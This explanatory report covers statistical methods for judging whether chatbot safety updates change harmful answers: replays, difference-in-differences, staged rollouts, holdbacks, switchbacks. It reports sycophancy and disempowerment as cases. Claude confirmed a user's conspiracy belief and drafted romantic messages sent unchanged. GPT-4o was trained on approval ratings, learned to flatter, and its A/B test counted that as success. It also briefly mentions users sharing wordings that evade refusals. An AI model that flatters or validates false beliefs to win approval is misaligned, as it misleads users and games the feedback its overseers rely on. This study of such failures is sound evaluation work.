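A safety summary is particularly hard to assess with a replay because it affects a later conversation, and a user who notices that ChatGPT has become more cautious may change what she tells it. OpenAI tested whether the summaries made ordinary chats worse and found no meaningful preference between answers with and without them. It did not publish how often users in crisis got safer answers after the release.

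#### How well replays predict live rates

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts made by replaying real conversations were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors about ten times that. A 65% fall in bad answers is a change by a factor of 2.9, so a typical replay could probably detect a fall that large but not one of 20%. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

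The forecast for emotional reliance was one of the worse ones. The replay predicted that bad answers would fall slightly between the reasoning models GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from 12.6 to 10.6 per 100,000, but the live rate rose to 32.1. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the replay set-up had matched the live system exactly, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. This one was wrong by a factor of 3, so a change in users' prompts cannot explain the whole error.

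The increase shows that live figures on emotional reliance can more than double between releases even when a replay suggests little will change. Because the increase comes from a before-and-after comparison, GPT-5.4 may not have caused all of it. It also does not show that the 80% improvement from October had disappeared, because that figure covered the Instant model and used a broader definition of bad answers.

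Outside evaluators cannot see live traffic, so they usually rely on simulated users. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent AI evaluator, published a test of 77 versions of models released since May 2024, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes had trouble with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. Because the evaluators, not the public, supplied the conversations, the results support the view that the models themselves have improved. The test cannot show how much of the improvement in October 2025 came from one update.

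OpenAI's safety reporting still covered simulated users in October 2026, when *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) included a section on them. In these tests, each model's answers influence what the simulated user writes next, so the tests are not strictly replays. They can detect problems that build up over a conversation, but only if the simulated users behave like real ones.

### A rise in Claude conversations that Anthropic did not attribute to a release

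OpenAI credited an update with a fall in bad answers. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic and two other institutions, found a rise in a different kind of harm around the time of a release but declined to attribute it to the new models. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", which could leave a user with false beliefs or in which the user hands over moral judgements and important decisions to the chatbot. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that a conspiracy was pursuing him, or wrote dozens of romantic messages for someone who sent them unchanged.

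Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to study a longer period, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They graded all of them with the same AI-based system. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May.

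False flags are less of a problem for this trend than for OpenAI's figures, because at a prevalence of 5%, 98% of the flags from the hypothetical classifier described earlier would be correct. The validation still leaves some uncertainty. The grader was within one severity level of a human rating more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error can turn a mild case into a moderate one, which counts towards the trend.

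#### Changes in topics and in who gives ratings

Over the year, all six topics with the most disempowerment potential grew as a share of rated conversations with Claude. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations from December 2025, about 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. At those rates, if 5% of all conversations moved from software to relationships, the overall rate would rise by about 0.35 percentage points without any change in the model.

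Sharma and colleagues found a similar increase when they looked only at conversations within the six high-risk topics, so the shift in topics cannot be the whole explanation. But each topic is broad. Conversations labelled as relationships might have changed from choosing a birthday present to deciding whether to leave an abusive partner. The share of users who appeared vulnerable also rose considerably, perhaps because more vulnerable people were using Claude or giving ratings, or because users had become more willing to reveal their problems.

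Sharma and colleagues point out that a better model could also change which conversations get ratings. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, and 300 of the others are complaints about simple tasks that Claude failed. If a new model stops failing at those tasks and the complaints disappear, the rate rises from 40 in 1,000 (4.0%) to 40 in 700 (5.7%), even though no conversation has become more harmful.

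Users also gave conversations with disempowerment potential a thumbs up more often than average. If Claude 4 pleased these users more than its predecessors did, more of them may have submitted ratings.

#### What a gradual rise does and does not rule out

Sharma and colleagues give two main reasons for not attributing the increase to the release. Claude's users may have changed, and the rate rose over several months instead of jumping immediately. The first reason is strong, because adjusting for topics cannot show that the people giving ratings in June resembled those in April.

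The second reason is weaker, because it counts against a sudden jump in disempowering answers from the new models only if everyone switched to them at once. Claude's users don't all switch together. In the December 2025 sample, about 60% of conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rest used other models. If people moved to Claude 4 over several weeks, even an immediate change in its answers would appear as a gradual rise in the total.

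Users may also take time to respond to a new model. Someone who finds that Claude agrees with her might bring it a small decision in the first week and a major one two months later. Sharma and colleagues suggest that releases could contribute to such feedback loops, and that people may become more comfortable seeking advice the longer they use Claude.

A slow effect is hard to distinguish from drift. Suppose a new model eventually raises the rate by 2 percentage points, and a quarter of the remaining effect appears each month. The rate will be 0.50 points higher after one month, 0.88 after two and 1.16 after three. Steady upward drift of 0.40 points a month, unrelated to the release, would raise it by 0.40, 0.80 and 1.20 points. With noisy monthly figures, nobody could tell the two apart. They differ clearly after six months (1.64 points compared with 2.40), but by late 2025 Anthropic had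 released further models, which could also have affected the rate.

Because the rise was gradual, a comparison around the release date cannot identify its cause, and Sharma and colleagues were right to be cautious. The gradual rise also does not show that Claude 4 had little effect.

Anthropic could test part of the explanation by running Claude 4 and its predecessors on conversations from before the release. If the new models' answers were no more disempowering than the old models', Anthropic could rule out a direct change in the models' behaviour. To measure a change in users' trust, it would have to keep a randomly chosen group of users on an older model for several months.

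## Staged rollouts, regional delays and rollbacks

A company must choose to keep a random group of users on an older model, but companies often make some users wait for an update for other reasons. An update may reach Canada in March and Australia in May, or a tenth of phones this week and the rest next week. The people still waiting use the old version through the same news, holidays and outages as those who have the update, so their results help an analyst estimate what would have happened without it.

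### Subtracting the comparison group's change

Suppose that bad answers fall from 3.0% to 2.0% in the countries that get a safety update. Over the same weeks they fall from 3.0% to 2.7% in countries that are still waiting for it. The method called difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first:

(2.0 − 3.0) − (2.7 − 3.0) = −0.7 percentage points

The arithmetic would be the same in an A/B test, but nobody assigned these countries at random. The estimate therefore depends on the parallel-trends assumption that, without the update, the rate in the first group would have changed as much as it did in the second.

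The continuity condition concerns one group at one moment, while parallel trends concerns two groups over the whole period. If a news story sends distressed people to the chatbot everywhere on release day, continuity fails, but parallel trends can still hold because both groups get the same surge. If teenagers gradually take up the chatbot only in the first group of countries, parallel trends fails over two months, but the change would hardly affect a comparison of two adjacent days. A hotline banner that appears on release day only in the updated countries violates both conditions.

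The parallel trends assumption also depends on the scale of measurement. If the waiting countries had started at 1.5% and fallen to 1.35%, they would have fallen by 0.15 percentage points, and the update's estimated effect would be −0.85 points. But that is also a fall of a tenth. The same proportional fall would have taken the updated countries from 3.0% to 2.7%, which makes the estimate −0.7 points. The data can't show which scale is right, so it helps to choose a comparison group that starts at a similar level.

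### An AI writing tool on a petition site

Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) used a regional delay of this kind in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*. Change.org, a petition website, added a tool that drafts petitions from a short description. The company tested it on some users in the United States, Britain and Canada from April to September 2023, then launched it fully there in October. Internal logistics delayed the Australian launch until late December, which left about eleven weeks for a comparison.

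Relative to Australia's petitions, the median length rose by about 54 words, from about 110, and the reading level rose by one and a half school grades. But in the November 2025 version of the paper, the share of petitions that reached ten signatures fell by 4.65 percentage points (95% interval −7.74 to −1.55).

That fall is less certain than the interval suggests, because there is only one comparison country. The main analysis groups its errors by month, which allows for shocks that affect every country at once but not for something peculiar to Australia that lasted all eleven weeks. In a 2026 revision, the estimated fall was 5.3 points, and grouping the errors by country gave an interval from −11.6 to +0.95. Four countries are too few for that interval to be reliable either. The results are good evidence against a large improvement but weak evidence that the tool did harm.

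Corpus and colleagues checked for parallel trends by fitting straight lines to the 65 weeks before testing began. Australia's slopes did not differ significantly from those of the other three countries, except for the number of people writing petitions, so a country can be a good comparison for one outcome and a poor one for another. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but they failed this check, so they appear only in a supplementary analysis that weights several countries together. A placebo launch on 1 October 2022, exactly a year early to match the season, produced no significant effects.

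#### The planned discontinuity analysis

The researchers had also planned a temporal-discontinuity analysis, with the start of the A/B test in April 2023 as the cutoff. After that date, the trends in length, vocabulary and reading level steepened more in the three countries with the tool than in the countries without it. The trends in signatures and comments seemed to steepen in both groups, so an analyst who looked only at the countries with the tool could have credited it with improving petitions' chances.

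The choice of date was awkward because access never went from nobody to everybody on a single day. In April, an unknown share of users got the tool, and Change.org kept changing its instructions during the test. By October, when everyone in the three countries got it, some had been using it for six months. The difference-in-differences analysis avoids this problem by leaving out the 26 weeks of testing. A discontinuity analysis can't do that, because it depends on the days closest to the cutoff.

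*The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* estimates that Google's AI-written search summaries raised daily comments by 12.0% in ordinary Reddit communities relative to adult ones, which the summaries exclude. It dates the change to 15 August 2024, when the summaries reached six more countries. But Google had launched them for all American users in May, so those users already had them for about three months of the baseline. The estimate therefore probably misses some of the effect on Americans.

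#### People who wrote two petitions

Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who wrote their first before the tool existed and their second with access to it, the odds of getting a comment within 30 days were 25% lower for the second petition. Among those who wrote both before the tool existed, the odds were 17.5% lower for the second. Only the first drop was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that access to AI was associated with worse results.

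The relevant figure is the difference between the two falls, which the paper's model estimates at −0.09 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.12. This is compatible with no difference. Second petitions did worse in every group, so someone who simply compared the same people before and after would have attributed the whole decline to the tool.

### How often a region has to wait

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* gives an idea of how often regional comparisons are possible. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, 11% were delayed or never released in the EU, and 7% in the UK.

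The percentages count both delayed releases and models that a company never released in the region. Either can provide a comparison group, but only if people there were using an older version of the same product in the meantime, because without access to the product they would have no conversations to grade. A delay may also affect only some channels. Claude 3 Opus reached the EU's web app 71 days late, but European developers could use it through the API on the same day as American ones.

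Such comparisons are also becoming rarer. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that reached the EU or Britain late. Several models went only to selected organisations, but these organisations make a poor treated group because the AI companies chose them.

These figures cover model launches, and safety updates may well be different. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data-protection law. A new filter or system prompt raises fewer legal questions than a new model, so a company would probably release it everywhere at once. Regional delays therefore give analysts a comparison group only occasionally, and a company that wants one will usually have to create it.

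### Staged app rollouts and early adopters

App developers routinely use the Google Play app store to offer a new version to a random percentage of users first. *A/B Testing using Google's Staged Rollouts* (Weber, 2017) describes how the video-streaming company Twitch tried to use this as an A/B test. Google chose who was eligible for the update, but Twitch could see only who had installed it. Twitch therefore compared people who updated with people who didn't, and the second group included some who had been eligible.

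The people who updated had been more active than the others before the new version came out. They also tended to have installed more updates in the past, though country and phone model made no significant difference. Updating was also slow, taking about two weeks to reach the 10% of users that Twitch had set for the rollout.

Weber used difference-in-differences to deal with the imbalance. He counted each user's sessions in the 14 days before the release and the 14 days after it, then compared the changes. The new version appeared to raise sessions by 5.4% (interval 3.9% to 6.9%). A time-series method gave an estimate of 4%.

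Subtracting earlier activity removes a constant difference between keen and casual users, but may not remove all the bias. Twitch counted people as treated if they updated within a week of the release. Someone on holiday that week would have been less likely to update by hand and would also have watched less. Whether someone counted as treated may therefore have depended partly on their activity after the release, which would make the new version look better than it was.

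#### Comparing by offer instead of by installation

A developer who knows which users got the offer can avoid this problem by comparing everyone who got it with everyone who didn't, whatever version they ended up using. Random selection makes these two groups alike. Percival's *Compliance bias in mobile experiments* starts from this standard solution.

Suppose a chatbot company offers a safety update to a random tenth of its app's users, and 60% of them install it within a week. Under the old version, these early installers would get bad answers 2.5% of the time and the other 40% would get them 3.75% of the time, an average of 3.0%. The update cuts the early installers' rate to 1.5%.

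| Comparison | Rates | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People who installed it against people without an offer | 1.5% and 3.0% | −1.5 points |
| Everyone with an offer against people without one | 2.4% and 3.0% | −0.6 points |
| The second estimate divided by the 60% who installed it | | −1.0 points |

The first comparison overstates the effect by half, because keen users got fewer bad answers to begin with. The second fairly measures what the offer achieved in its first week. As in the fuzzy design, dividing that result by the share of users who switched gives the effect on those users.

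Even a correct early estimate describes only early adopters. In an example from Google Play, Percival found that heavy users were over-represented among those who had updated, and that estimates made early in a rollout differed from later ones. He suggests predicting who will update and matching those people with similar users who were not offered the update.

Chatbot companies can often avoid early-adopter bias because the model runs on their own servers, so they can move a random tenth of accounts to the new model without asking anyone to install anything. The bias returns when a company offers an opt-in preview, as in Microsoft's Windows study, or gives paying customers the update first. It also returns when a safety feature requires a new version of the app. LinkedIn proposed its bug-fix calibration for that situation.

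### When users affect one another

A staged rollout can correctly measure a change's effect at 10% of users and still mispredict its effect at 100%. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a LinkedIn test in which the measured benefit of a change shrank as the company extended it to more participants in a marketplace. The likely reason is competition, since a tool that helps one advertiser win customers is worth less when its rivals have it too. Statisticians call it interference when one person's treatment affects another's outcome. In a social network, interference can instead make the benefit grow as more users get the change, since people comment more when their friends do.

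Suppose a safety update persuades more people in crisis to call a helpline that can answer 1,000 extra calls a day. When 10% of users have the update, they make 500 extra calls a day and the helpline answers them all. When all users have it, they make 5,000 extra calls a day and the helpline answers only 1,000. A company that multiplied its early result by ten would overstate the number of people helped by a factor of five.

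The rate of bad answers is less exposed to interference, because one user's conversation seldom changes the reply another user gets. But people share wordings that get past a model's refusals. Few will look for wordings that work on the new version while only 1% of users have it, and many more will once everyone does.

A shrinking estimate doesn't prove interference, because the later stages of a rollout also take place in different weeks. Han and colleagues offer a formal test for rollouts that assign people at random at each stage:

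1. Select people whose own version stayed the same between two stages.
2. Measure how much each person's outcome changed.
3. Check whether the change was related to how many of their contacts or competitors had the new version.
4. Shuffle the other people's assignments many times and repeat the check. If the real relationship is stronger than almost all of the shuffled ones, people are probably affecting one another.

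The analyst has to guess who might affect whom. A wrong guess makes real interference harder to detect, but it does not cause false alarms. A chatbot has no list of its users' friends, so the analyst might guess that people in the same workplace or city affect each other.

### Random holdbacks

A company launching an update can keep a small random group on the old version for a while, which is called a holdback. This is an A/B test with a very uneven split, so even if a hotline banner goes live for everyone on the same morning as the update, its effect largely cancels out when the two groups are compared.

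A holdback, the group kept on the old model, can be small because the group with the new model is so large. Detecting a drop from 5 to 2.5 bad replies per 100,000 takes about 940,000 replies from each group in an even split, but only about 630,000 from the holdback when nearly everyone has the new model.

We can use the same figures to estimate the harm a holdback might do. If the update really does halve the rate, the holdback group will get about 31 bad replies instead of 16, so the experiment causes about 15 more. Those could be replies to suicidal people, and a company may reasonably refuse to accept that. But without a holdback, it may take much longer to notice an update that makes matters worse for everyone.

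The company could give every account the update within a week, each on a day chosen by lottery. Nobody would wait long, and on every day except the last, a random group would still be on the old version. This measures immediate effects well, but it can't detect a change in users' trust that takes months to develop.

### Switching back and forth

If a company can't run two versions side by side, or interference would spoil the comparison, it can switch everyone between the old and new versions at random times. This is called a switchback experiment. Ahmia's rotation of search warnings was similar, but its single-message days followed a fixed order.

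Suppose that a company draws lots to choose 14 of the next 28 days for the new version and uses the old one on the rest. If the rate of bad answers varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the standard error of the difference is:

0.3 × √(1/14 + 1/14) ≈ 0.11 points

The limit is again the number of days, not the number of conversations. But unlike with a single release date, a news story is equally likely to fall on an old-version day or a new-version one. There are about 40 million ways to choose the 14 days, so the analyst can compare the real result with the results that other schedules would have given, without assuming anything about trends.

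The main difficulty is that the effects of one version can now carry over to the next at every switch. Longer periods and a gap after each switch reduce the problem, but they leave fewer periods to compare. Switching also works better for updates that users may not notice, such as a filter going on and off, than for ones they would notice, such as a daily change in a chatbot's personality.

### The GPT-4o release and rollback

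OpenAI's withdrawal of its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 resembled one cycle of a switchback, though nobody chose the dates at random. The table combines OpenAI's account with details from The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began rolling out the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished the rollout |
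| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished restoring it for free users overnight, with paying users due to follow later that day |

A rollback gives an analyst a second cutoff, at which the update's effect should reverse. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 replies are sycophantic before a release, 52 while the update is live and 24 after the rollback. The rate rises by 32 at the first cutoff and falls by 28 at the second. If the underlying rate was drifting upwards by 2 per period, the update's effect was 30, the average of the rise and the fall.

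A stricter grader could also explain part of the same numbers. If OpenAI had introduced one with the release and kept it after the rollback, the grader could have added 4 and the update 28. Two cutoffs therefore narrow down the size of the effect but don't determine it exactly. They also can't separate the effects of changes that were released and rolled back together. The April update combined new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and OpenAI suspects that several of these contributed to the sycophancy.

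Both real cutoffs were blurred. The complete update ran with its original system prompt for only about two days, mostly over a weekend. The weekend before was Easter, so even comparing the two weekends would have been doubtful. The change to the system prompt then removed part of the effect before the rollback began.

Publicity also differed between the two dates. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively, so few people would have come to try it on the Thursday. By the Monday, users were complaining publicly and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the chatbot annoying. By then, many people were probably testing it for flattery, which could have raised the measured rate of flattery just before the rollback and exaggerated the apparent improvement.

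The rollback allows one more comparison, because for some hours on the Tuesday free users had the old version back while some paying users probably still had the new one. An analyst with OpenAI's data could compare how the rate of sycophantic replies changed in each group, if the two rates would otherwise have moved in parallel that day. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives this rate before, during or after the update.

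#### What the A/B test measured

The A/B test and OpenAI's offline evaluations both looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. It decided to trust the users' reactions.

Those reactions were an especially poor guide here. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test's measures included the same kind of ratings. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattering people, the test would have recorded the flattery as a success, and a larger test would only have measured users' approval more precisely. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

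A small experiment suggests that users may not notice the problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to fix faulty models using two chatbots. One chatbot tended to agree with the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable one, yet they rated the two about equally for helpfulness and reliability, and 71% reported no difference between them. With only 24 people, the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings. But an A/B test based on those ratings would have found little difference between the chatbots, while one that measured the students' work would have favoured the chatbot that corrected them.

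After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, which would make sycophancy one of the measured outcomes. It also proposed an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could try new models early. Their comments could reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure, but their ratings would have the same early-adopter bias that Twitch found.
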